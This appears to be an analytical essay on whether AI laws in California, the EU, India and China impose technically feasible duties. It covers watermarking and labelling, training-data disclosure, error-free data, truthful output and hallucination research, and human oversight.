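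On the same day, Newsom signed Becker's SB 1000, which revised the rules for generators and took effect immediately. Becker had argued that the original law no longer accurately described the leading methods of marking content, and that some methods could not yet withstand compression or deliberate attack (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *California AI Transparency Act*, 2026).

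The current text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, makes four main changes. It drops the million-user threshold, so it covers a student who publishes an image generator. Companies no longer have to offer visible labels. The licensing rules now apply only to licensees whom the company can identify, and companies do not have to monitor those licensees. The feasibility qualifier has moved to the front of the hidden-mark duty, which now begins "To the extent it is technically feasible".

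Before this change, a company had to include a hidden mark, and the qualifier limited how much information the mark carried and how permanent it was. Now the qualifier covers the duty to include a mark at all. This leaves more room for a company to argue that it need not add one, because no mark is "extraordinarily difficult" to remove. However, the words "to the extent" suggest that the company must add the best mark available, and a court would probably prefer that reading.

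Visible labels were technically feasible. Several companies already label AI images, and SB 942 had only required companies to give users the option of a label. TechNet nevertheless welcomed the revision for dropping "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements". Becker gave a better reason for the change, that people might assume anything without a label was authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which had sponsored AB 3211, objected that visible labels were still the easiest way for consumers to recognise AI content.

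The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. SB 1000 also ends any lawsuit brought under the earlier wording if the company's conduct is legal under the new wording.

### Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act

The EU's rule covers text as well as images, audio and video. Under Article 50(2), a company that provides a generator must ensure that its outputs are marked in a machine-readable format and "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The company's technical solutions must also be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". In judging what is feasible, the company may take into account the limitations of each type of content, the cost, and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

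The sponsor of AB 3211 told the Assembly that insights from EU regulators had helped shape the bill. In its June analysis, the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted at length from the recital that explains the EU AI Act's marking requirement, including the phrase "as far as this is technically feasible". But the bill's main watermarking duty had no comparable qualifier until August 2024.

The EU's qualifier limits how good the marks have to be, but it does not limit the requirement in the provision's first sentence that outputs be marked and detectable. Taken literally, that requirement covers even a chatbot's one-word answer, which cannot hold a watermark, though a regulator would presumably read the two sentences together. The article also exempts systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied, so a company does not have to mark a text after only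 correcting its punctuation.

The Act generally exempts free and open-source systems, but not from Article 50. Developers who publish a generator's weights must therefore mark its outputs too, even though users can remove the marking software. Article 50's technical feasibility qualifier probably protects a developer who supplied a working watermark that someone else disabled. It is less clear whether a developer could omit the watermark because users could disable it.

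Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. For generators already on the market, the Digital Omnibus gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, two months less than the Commission had proposed. The rule now applies to all generators, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover (for large companies, whichever is higher).

The Commission's voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. Its first draft, from December 2025, asked them to combine methods, such as signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because no single method met all the requirements. Combining them is sensible for images, but text usually loses its metadata when copied, so a company has to rely on the watermark.

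The code leaves out texts under 200 tokens, but the Act has no minimum length. A company that doesn't mark short replies therefore relies on regulators and courts to accept the code's interpretation of "technically feasible".

In the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the working group on the EU's marking rules describe those rules as "aligned" with California's. The two sets of rules are similar for images, audio and video, but only the EU's require chatbot companies to mark their text answers.

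### India's ten per cent rule

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft labelling rules on 22 October 2025. The rules would have required companies offering tools for making synthetic content to add a visible label covering at least 10% of an image's surface, or an audible label during the first 10% of a recording. These companies would also have had to embed permanent metadata or a unique identifier, and not let anyone modify, suppress or remove it. Large social media platforms would have had to ask users whether their uploads were synthetic and use technical measures to verify the answers.

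The 10% rule was feasible but clumsy. On an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a full-width label would have had to be 100 pixels high. The rule worked worse for audio. An hour-long audiobook read by a synthetic voice would have needed a six-minute announcement, while a five-second clip would have needed one lasting half a second, which is too short to understand.

The requirement for permanent metadata was infeasible. A company can stop its own software from deleting metadata, but it cannot control what users and other programs do to the file.

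On 10 February 2026 the ministry issued final rules that addressed both problems. They took effect ten days later. Labels must be prominent, but the 10% figure is gone. The duty to embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism applies "to the extent technically feasible". The final definition of synthetic content covers audio and visual material that people might take for a real person or event, and excludes routine editing done in good faith. The draft definition could have been read to include text.

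Platforms still have to verify users' declarations, using automated tools or other suitable measures. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, objected to the final rules keeping this requirement. The requirement is much like the one California legislators removed from AB 3211 in August 2024, and it has the same technical weakness, because a platform needs a classifier to check any content that lacks a readable mark.

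If users uploaded 100 million genuine photographs and videos a day and a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them as AI-generated, the platform would have a million genuine items to relabel or investigate daily. A mistaken label could be particularly harmful to someone who had filmed police violence, because officials could cite the label to dismiss the video.

The rules call for "appropriate" measures, so a platform does not have to be right every time. But a platform that fails to act on unlabelled synthetic content risks losing its protection from liability for what users post, so it has a reason to label doubtful items as synthetic. Platforms can meet the duty if it only requires a reasonable attempt to check, but not if courts or officials expect the checks to be reliable.

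### Blanket duties in 43 legislative documents

*AI Watermarking*, by Fábrega and colleagues, examines 43 legislative documents, including seven enacted laws, and describes what companies had deployed. It finds that duties covering all of a system's outputs can be unachievable if read literally.

Most of the 43 documents had not become law, so the study is better evidence of what legislators propose than of what companies have to do. But the finding applies to the EU's rule as well as to AB 3211. A qualifier on how strong a mark must be does not help when an output cannot hold a mark. California and India avoided most of this problem by not covering text. The EU's law does cover text, and its only minimum text length is in a voluntary code.

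## Disclosing what a model was trained on

People who suspect a company trained an AI model on their work usually have no way to check. Legislators in Europe and the United States have tried to make developers disclose their training data. California's AB 412 would originally have required a list of every registered copyrighted work used in training, which nobody can compile for material collected from the open web. But developers can describe where their data came from, and the EU's disclosure rule mostly requires information they already have or could easily have kept.

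### How developers assemble a training set

Much of the text used to train a large language model comes from the web. A developer can run its own crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies, or download pages that the non-profit Common Crawl has already collected. The developer may add books and archives licensed from publishers, conversations with users of its products, and synthetic data, which another AI model has generated.

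The developer then processes this material, typically in four steps:

1. Software extracts the main text of each page and discards menus, adverts and footers. Copyright notices and photographers' credits often disappear at this stage.
2. Filters remove spam, illegal material and badly written pages.
3. Deduplication removes repeated text. If five websites carried the same article, four copies go, and the one that remains may not be the original.
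4. The developer mixes the sources in chosen proportions and converts the text into tokens.

The finished model contains no index of the works it was trained on, so the developer has to rely on records made while building it. A developer that keeps each page's web address through all four steps can list every page later. Hugging Face did this for FineWeb, a public dataset of about 15 trillion tokens taken from Common Crawl. If an average page has 1,000 tokens and an average address has 100 characters, the addresses for a dataset of that size take up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Searching the text itself is also practical. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches trillions of tokens of training data within seconds and finds exact matches for text written by one of the institute's models.

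Records of other sources are less complete. A licence normally identifies the publisher, but users may have deleted conversations that were used for training. Synthetic data may contain no trace of its origins. If one model learns from novels and then writes training text for a second model, a search of the second model's data may find none of the novels.

Many companies do not document their training data even internally, for fear of finding personal information or copyrighted material, according to research quoted in *AB 412* (2026), an analysis of the bill by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. Such a company may truthfully say that it cannot list the sources of an old model. This is a good reason to exempt old models from a disclosure law, but not new ones, because companies can start keeping records when the law requires it.

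### Why nobody can list every copyrighted work

A list of web addresses does not identify the works found at them. In the United States, copyright exists from the moment somebody writes down or records an original work. Authors do not have to register it, and most people who post online never do, so developers have no complete register to consult.

AB 412 covered only registered works. This would have made the list shorter but harder to compile, because developers would have had to find out which of billions of items were registered. People can search the US Copyright Office's online catalogue, which goes back to 1978, by title, name or registration number. But EFF (2026), a digital rights group that opposed the bill, pointed out that the catalogue does not allow mass automated searches. People can also register many photographs as a group, with little information about each one, and can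 register a work after a developer has searched for it. Industry groups added that the records do not necessarily identify the current owner.

Books, films and commercial music recordings are much easier to list than web pages, because they have titles, known publishers and often standard identification numbers. When Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, the parties drew up a list of nearly 500,000 works so that authors could claim their share. Legislators could feasibly require an itemised list of the books in a training set, but not of everything from the open web.

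### From copyrighted data to all "content" in the EU

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers of generative AI models publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of training data protected by copyright. A summary was less demanding than an itemised list, but companies would still have had to separate protected from unprotected data. That is difficult on the web, where an old poem may be free to use while the introduction above it is not.

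The final AI Act removed this problem by extending the duty to all training content, whether or not copyright protects it. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers of general-purpose models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". This duty is broader than Parliament's version but easier to meet, because a company can describe its sources without deciding who owns them.

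The phrase "sufficiently detailed" left a lot open. A recital explains that the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed", and that it should help copyright holders enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) turned this into a form that companies have to use. It asks for different amounts of detail about different sources:

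- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images.
- **Licensed data:** only whether the company has licences with rights holders, and for what types of data.
- **Data from the company's own crawlers:** the crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates of collection, the kinds of websites visited, and a list of the main domain names.
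- **User data:** whether the company used it, and which products it came from.
- **Synthetic data:** the models that generated it.

The company also has to give the total amount of each type of data, but only as a very wide range. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so two models could fall in the same range even if one was trained on 10,000 times as much text as the other. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed a more detailed template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission watered down its proposals for precise figures.

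The list of domain names is the most specific requirement. A company must rank the domains by how much content it took from each and list the top 10%. If its crawlers took content from a million domains, it would list 100,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so here they would list 1,000. A crawler has to know a page's address to visit it, so any company that kept its crawling records can produce such a list.

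This requirement has a large gap because it applies only to pages that a company or its contractors crawled. If the company downloaded the same pages from Common Crawl, it has to name Common Crawl as a dataset but does not have to list the domains.

*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) argues that the Act asks for a summary because documenting every item in a trillion-token dataset is infeasible. The Commission instead says that it did not require details of individual works because that would go beyond a "summary" and because it had to protect trade secrets. The template does allow for feasibility for models released before 2 August 2025. If a company no longer has some of the information, or could retrieve it only with disproportionate effort, it may leave a gap and explain why.

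### One web page under both kinds of duty

If a developer's crawler saves a newspaper page with an article, a photograph and 40 reader comments, it may have saved 42 separate works. The table compares a duty to list every registered work and its owner with the EU's duty to publish a summary.

| Part of the page | Itemised list | EU summary |
|---|---|---|
| Article | Find out whether the newspaper or a freelance reporter owns it, and whether either has registered it | Mention news websites; list the newspaper's domain if it is in the top 10% |
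| Photograph | Look for it in a catalogue that describes works but does not show them, possibly under an entry for hundreds of photographs | Mention press photographs, if the model was trained on images |
| Comments | Identify up to 40 people from their usernames and check whether any of them registered what they wrote | Mention reader comments |

The developer could spend days on the itemised entry and still get it wrong. It could write the relevant part of the summary in a few minutes, but the reporter would learn little from it. If the newspaper's domain is listed, she knows that the developer used something from the site, but not whether her article passed the filters. If the domain is missing, the developer may still have used the article, because the newspaper may be too small to be in the top 10% or the page may have come from Common Crawl.

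The Commission recommends that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a domain that is not on the list. Such answers would help the reporter and be easy for most developers to give, but they are voluntary. Legislators could also have required a searchable list of page addresses. She would learn more from it, and developers could produce it for new models, but rivals could use it to study which pages a developer had selected.

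### What developers have published

The EU's duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could not enforce it for the first year. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quoted everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3, which came to about a paragraph from each company. OpenAI's paragraph mentioned public information from the internet and information from partners, users, and its own staff and contractors, but named no datasets.

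A few smaller developers did much better. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) used 242 criteria to score the five documents found in a January 2026 search. The Swiss AI Initiative's summary for its Apertus models scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 scored above 80% on both. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Its answer to a question about the use of public data was that Microsoft follows the laws on personal information. Microsoft had not labelled the document as its official summary, so may not have intended it as one.

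These scores mainly reflect how fully and clearly developers filled in the template, since outsiders can rarely check the answers against the data. Developers with less to disclose can also score well more easily. Bria AI, which trains its image generator only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness partly because the template requires little information about licences. But Apertus and SmolLM3 are good evidence that a developer using web data can complete the form, and neither comes from an especially rich company.

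The large developers published more once enforcement was about to begin. By 7 August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that none of them listed the domains the company had crawled. Most companies named Common Crawl but not the dated releases they had used, so a newspaper could not check whether its pages were included. Some, including Mistral, left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them.

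The AI Accountability Lab's continuing survey, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80 training-data summaries and 46 models that appear to need a summary but don't have one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+. The top grades still go to small developers of open models, such as the French company Pleias.

Technical infeasibility does not explain most of these omissions, since a company knows its crawler's name and which release of Common Crawl it downloaded. The AI Office can fine a large company as much for failing to comply as for breaking the Act's marking rule. The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

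### AB 2013 and the trade secret objection

In the United States, Representative Adam Schiff introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act in 2024. The bill would have required anyone who created or altered a training dataset for a generative AI system to send the Copyright Office a sufficiently detailed summary of any copyrighted works in it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 412* (2025). It had the same weakness as the European Parliament's text, because developers would have had to know which works were protected. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without passing.

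California came closer to the EU's solution. AB 2013, enacted in 2024 and in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The law covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and lists 12 categories of information for the summary, according to Goodwin (2026), a law firm. These include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, how the developer processed them, and whether they contain personal information or synthetic data.

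Developers must also say whether the datasets include material protected by copyright. They can answer this easily, but the answer is yes for practically any model trained on the web, so it isn't very informative. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026) concluded that even with AB 2013 in force, copyright holders would have to file a lawsuit to learn whether a developer had used a particular work. Many artists cannot afford a lawsuit, and they may need the information to have a case at all. If an AI image resembles a little-known artist's painting, a court will want evidence that the developer had access to the painting, since two people can independently produce similar works.

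Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports, and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public. It also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague and that it compelled speech. These arguments are mostly about whether California may require the disclosures, rather than whether xAI is able to make them.

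In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The ruling concerned whether xAI was likely to win, so it did not settle the case. xAI appealed, and CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, expected a decision from the appeals court later in 2026, according to its guide *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. AB 2013 remains in force during the appeal, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published disclosures under it.

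A summary could help competitors a lot if it described a developer's filters and the exact proportions of its data mix, but neither the EU nor California requires that much detail. Open Future argues that a list of domains would reveal no real secrets, because all the major developers train on nearly everything publicly available. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it until those developers publish their lists.

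Developers have other reasons for saying little about their training data. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes that OpenAI published the composition of GPT-3's training data but not GPT-4's. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Copyright lawsuits may also discourage disclosure, because a detailed summary could give plaintiffs evidence. EFF counted more than 100 such cases against AI companies in the United States by May 2026.

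### AB 412 and searches on request

AB 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, was meant to let copyright holders find out whether a model was trained on their work, which AB 2013 does not do. The March 2025 version required developers to document every registered work they had trained on, along with its owner. Developers could either publish these records or give each owner a complete list of that owner's works within seven days of a request. Industry groups called the bill "manifestly impossible". They were right about material from the web, for the reasons the newspaper page illustrates.

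The Assembly committee's solution was to have copyright owners help with the search. Developers would document the works they knew about and make "reasonable efforts" to identify others. Owners could send an approximate fingerprint of a work, which still matches if the work has been slightly changed, and the developer would compare it with its training data.

One way to fingerprint a text is to record every sequence of eight consecutive words. An 800-word article has 793 of these. If a website cuts the first 100 words, 693 sequences remain, so 87% of the original sequences still match. In practice, software converts the sequences into numbers and compares only a sample of them, which speeds up the search and prevents anyone from reconstructing the article from its fingerprint. Developers already use similar methods to remove duplicates. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of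 Chicago who supported the bill, told the committee that fingerprinting a dataset takes a single pass and costs much less than the processing developers already do.

Opponents replied that developers do not train on everything they collect, and that they clean, divide and tokenise the data first. The first point is fair, because finding a work in a collection does not prove that the developer trained on it without records of what the developer selected. Tokenising is not much of an obstacle, since software can generally turn tokens back into text.

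False matches are a bigger problem for images, which have fewer distinctive features to compare after cropping and resizing. If a dataset has 10 billion images and the software wrongly matches one pair in a billion, each photograph an owner submits will produce about 10 false matches. A person can check 10 matches by eye, but not the matches that would result if thousands of photographers each submitted all their work.

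The Assembly passed the bill 45–16. By May 2026 the bill gave developers 30 days to respond and let them report works that were "likely" to be in the data separately from those they knew they had used. This was more realistic than asking for a complete list within a week. In June Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop most of the technical instructions and the duty to document works in advance. Developers would then have had to search only when an owner asked.

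BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, still said this duty "cannot realistically be performed". It argued that the registration numbers owners had to supply almost never appear in training data. It also cited the maxim in California's Civil Code that "the law never requires impossibilities", and suggested that courts might refuse to enforce the bill.

BSA's objection is not decisive, because the last version of the California Legislature's *AB 412* (2025), dated 30 June 2026, would not have limited developers to searching by registration number. They could have asked owners for any other information reasonably necessary for the search, as long as they did not demand a copy suitable for training. A photographer could have sent a digital fingerprint of a picture or perhaps a very small version of it. The search had to be in good faith and "reasonably calculated to produce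 accurate and complete results", so a developer could have missed a work without breaking the law. A company that ignored requests would have faced penalties of $1,000 a day, but it would have had 30 days after a warning to comply before an owner could sue.

The last version was therefore largely feasible, but it no longer dealt with record-keeping. Developers had to search only the datasets and records they still had, and the only records they had to keep were the owners' requests. A developer that deleted its training data could have truthfully answered every request by saying it had found nothing. The bill could have closed this gap at little cost by requiring developers to keep the training data for future models, or at least an index of it, except for personal data they have to delete.

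A Senate committee shelved AB 412 on 13 August 2026, and the bill died when the legislative session ended.

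## Error-free data, truthful output and full human understanding

Early drafts of AI rules in the EU and China required training data to be free of errors, AI output to be true, and the people overseeing a system to understand it fully. No company could guarantee any of this. Legislators and regulators softened all three requirements, but companies still have to do real work to meet the final versions, and an inspector could tell if a company ignored them.

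### Errors in training data

The AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Many of these systems learn from labelled examples. A bank might train one on past loans, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted", and set some aside to test it. The Commission's 2021 draft of Article 10(3) required both the training and test data to be "free of errors and complete".

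In the same year, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) showed that some of the best-known datasets fell short of that standard. In the test data of ten datasets that researchers commonly used to compare models, on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Software flagged items whose labels looked wrong, and five people reviewed each flagged item, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

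| Dataset | Contents | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.9% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5.8% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 10.1% |

These figures are old and do not measure the data companies use today. They are also minimums, because nobody checked the items the software did not flag.

More checking could not have solved the problem, because a dataset can hardly be "free of errors" if people cannot agree on the correct labels, as happened with ImageNet. Of the 2,916 wrong labels, 1,428 had an obvious correction, because most of the five people agreed on the label that the software suggested. For 597 pictures, most thought that both the original and the suggested label were right, and for 293, most thought that neither was. For the other 598, no answer had a majority.

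Label errors could still lead a company to choose the worse model. Correcting them did not change how the models ranked on the original ImageNet data, but Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled items became just 6% more prevalent, a small model would do better than a larger one on correct labels.

### Complete and representative for what?

No dataset contains everything, so "complete" only makes sense in relation to a purpose. Photographs of German motorways in summer might be complete enough for software that counts cars there in July, but they would be badly incomplete for software that steers a bus in Finland in January.

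"Representative" has the same problem. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients have a rare condition. A representative sample of 10,000 patients would include about 100 of them. If diagnostic software got 10 of those 100 wrong, its true error rate for the group could be from about 5% to 18%. To measure it more precisely, the developer would need to add patients with the condition, which would make the sample less representative of the hospital. Which sample is better depends on what the developer wants to find out.

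The amendments in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) dealt with this by requiring data to be "sufficiently representative" and "as complete as possible in view of the intended purpose". They also asked companies to vet their data for errors and limited the article's quality criteria to what was technically feasible for the type of product.

The final law also requires "sufficiently representative" data and refers to the intended purpose, but it uses the Council's qualifier, "to the best extent possible", instead of Parliament's broader one.

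Read literally, the Council's phrase is still very demanding. A company could make almost any dataset a little cleaner by paying more people to check it, and Article 10(3) does not mention cost, although the Act's rule on marking AI content does. A regulator would presumably accept that checking has to stop somewhere. The European Commission unhelpfully introduces the article on its website with a summary that still describes the data as "free of errors", although the summary is not legally binding.

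The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so no regulator has yet had to decide how much checking is enough. When the duties apply, Article 10(2) will give inspectors more evidence to assess. It requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, examining it for bias, and identifying gaps, and a company that followed them should have records.

An inspector could also test the data directly. If a company reports that 1% of its labels are wrong, a recheck of 1,000 random items should find about 10 errors. Finding 40 would be strong evidence that the company's figure was too low. The inspector would then have to ask whether the company could have done better. In many cases it could have, because free software like that used by Northcutt and colleagues can narrow down which items people need to check. On ImageNet, it reduced the number from 50,000 to 5,440.

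### "True and accurate" output in China

On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated them into English as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The regulator published the final rules, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in July.

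| | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Providers must take "effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must be able to "ensure" its veracity and accuracy | Providers must take "effective measures" to improve its quality |
| Content that triggers a correction | Anything that breaks the rules | Illegal content |
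| Correction | Filter it, and prevent it from recurring within three months by retraining or similar means | Promptly stop generating and spreading it, fix the problem by retraining or similar means, and report it |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases that no other law covers | None |

The draft applied to all generated content. Taken literally, it would have prohibited short stories and pictures of dragons because they are not true. The final measures let providers consider the type of service, so a company can hold a medical chatbot to a higher standard of accuracy than a storytelling app.

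Because the draft required output to be true, every false statement that a user reported would have triggered the three-month deadline. Under the final measures, an ordinary mistake, such as a wrong film release date, triggers no requirement unless it is also illegal. Providers still may not generate "false and harmful information" that other laws prohibit.

Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released*, attribute the changes to industry feedback and fuller consideration of technical limitations. They are lawyers who advise companies in China, but the new wording fits their account. The comment period closed on 10 May, according to Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, and the regulator approved the measures 13 days later, on 23 May. Six other government bodies also signed them before publication.

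### Why language models state falsehoods

A provider that met the draft's standard for training data would still have broken the draft's rule on output. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can be expected to produce falsehoods even if its training data contains none.

Models learn patterns, and some facts have no pattern. A model that has read a lot of English can work out how to spell an unfamiliar word, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model will get wrong from how many appear only once in its training data. If many birthdays appear just once, there are probably many others that do not appear at all. For facts of this kind, they prove that with at least 99% probability

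false-answer rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and w is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data, and it is usually small after the first stage of training. Suppose a model learns from 100 million statements about birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the two middle terms come to about 0.5% and 1.5%. If δ is negligible, the model will get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

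This limit applies to a "base model", which has only learned to imitate text. Companies then train the model further to be useful and honest, which can teach it to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that answer. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guessed would score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that did not.

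"Why Language Models Hallucinate" suggests telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and "I don't know" scores 0. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose an average of 1 point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should say that it doesn't know.

The Chinese draft's requirement that output be "true and accurate" was technically infeasible for general-purpose chatbots, which the draft evidently meant to allow. A developer could have met it with a system that Kalai and colleagues describe, which avoids false answers by using a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would want to use such a system as a chatbot.

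Models can also give wrong answers when the prompt contains the right information. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) analyses how a model may give an answer that was common in its training data instead of one that the user's prompt supports. For example, a model might confuse a little-known scientist with a famous one of the same name, even though the user has described the right person. Supplying a model with correct documents therefore does not guarantee a correct answer, although it helps.

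### Error rates in 2026

Models have become much better at admitting what they don't know. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, had a "hallucination rate" of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. This was the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. In June, the rates quoted in *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) ranged from 28% for GLM-5.2 to 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The test has since been updated, so the comparison is rough.

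According to arrowtsx.dev, these percentages measure how often a model gave a false answer instead of saying that it didn't know, counting only the questions it failed to answer correctly. A model that got half the questions right would give false answers to about 2% of all the questions if its hallucination rate were 4.2%, and to 47% if its rate were 94%.

Results on other tests are less impressive. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports OpenAI's own figures, which show that GPT-6.1 Terra reduced factual errors from 53.6% to 16.7%. The 16.7% is for a setting in which the model does little reasoning before it answers. The paper also cites a First Page Sage study in which web search and longer reasoning lowered the rate to 8.6%. Telling a model to flag its uncertainty reduced false statements by 26.9%. In practice, "effective measures" probably means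 methods like these, and a provider can show whether it has adopted them.

Lower error rates have not prevented harm, partly because so many people now rely on AI. Voss notes that by June 2026 a public tracker had listed 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court ordered lawyers to pay more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations.

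### Why retraining cannot rule out a repeat

The draft gave companies three months to prevent bad output from recurring, through retraining or similar methods. A company could easily have retrained its model in that time, but ensuring that the output would not recur was infeasible.

Retraining can make a particular answer less likely, but the software picks words partly at random, and users can phrase the same question in many ways. Suppose retraining reduces the chance of a false claim to one in a million relevant replies. Over a million such replies, there is still a 63% chance that the claim will appear at least once. The company would also struggle to demonstrate even this rate, since it would need about three million test replies without the false claim.

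Retraining can also cause new errors. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning a model on new information at first reduced its hallucinations but later increased them.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open-weight model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Correcting one would have left the other two. Newer models are more consistent, but they still make mistakes on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures whether models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*).

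An output filter can reliably block an exact sentence, so the draft would have been feasible if "repeat generation" had meant only producing the same words again. But such a filter would miss the same falsehood in different words. A broader filter would catch more rewordings but would also block some true statements, such as a news report explaining that the claim is false.

The final measures require a provider to fix the problem, but they set no deadline and don't require a guarantee that it will never recur. Inspectors can ask the provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms, and to give them technical help. They could ask the model several hundred versions of the question before and after a correction. A large drop in how often the false answer appeared would be good evidence that the provider's measures were effective. It would be hard to call them effective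 if nothing changed or the provider had never tested the correction. The authorities can order a provider to correct a violation, and suspend its service if it refuses.

### From "fully" to "properly" understanding a system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. The 2021 draft required them to be able to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system. The European Parliament preferred "sufficiently understand the relevant capacities and limitations". The final text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, is "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations".

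The draft required less than the word "fully" suggests. The duty applied "as appropriate to the circumstances" and concerned what the system could and could not do, which is easier to know than how it reaches each answer. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), a guide to putting the draft into practice, took the technical side of the duty to mean that engineers could accurately describe what the system can and cannot do. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) summarises the duty as understanding the system's capabilities and limitations, and leaves out "fully".

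Even on this reading, full understanding of a complex system was impossible. A model that recognises skin cancer may fail on pictures from a new type of camera, and nobody will know until somebody tries one. Overseers can learn the limitations developers have found. The word "properly" allows for this, and "relevant" means they do not have to learn about failures that cannot occur in their work.

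On a stricter reading, an overseer would have to know how the system would respond to any possible case. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proved that no simple explanation of a complex model can provide this. Rao treats a model as a function f that turns each input into an output, and an explanation as another function g that tries to predict the same outputs. The complexity of a function, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that can calculate it. If

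K(g) < K(f) − c

where c is a constant that depends only on the type of computer, then g must differ from f for at least one input.

The proof is by contradiction. If a much simpler explanation matched the model on every input, the program for the explanation would also compute the model, and it would be shorter than the shortest program that can do so.

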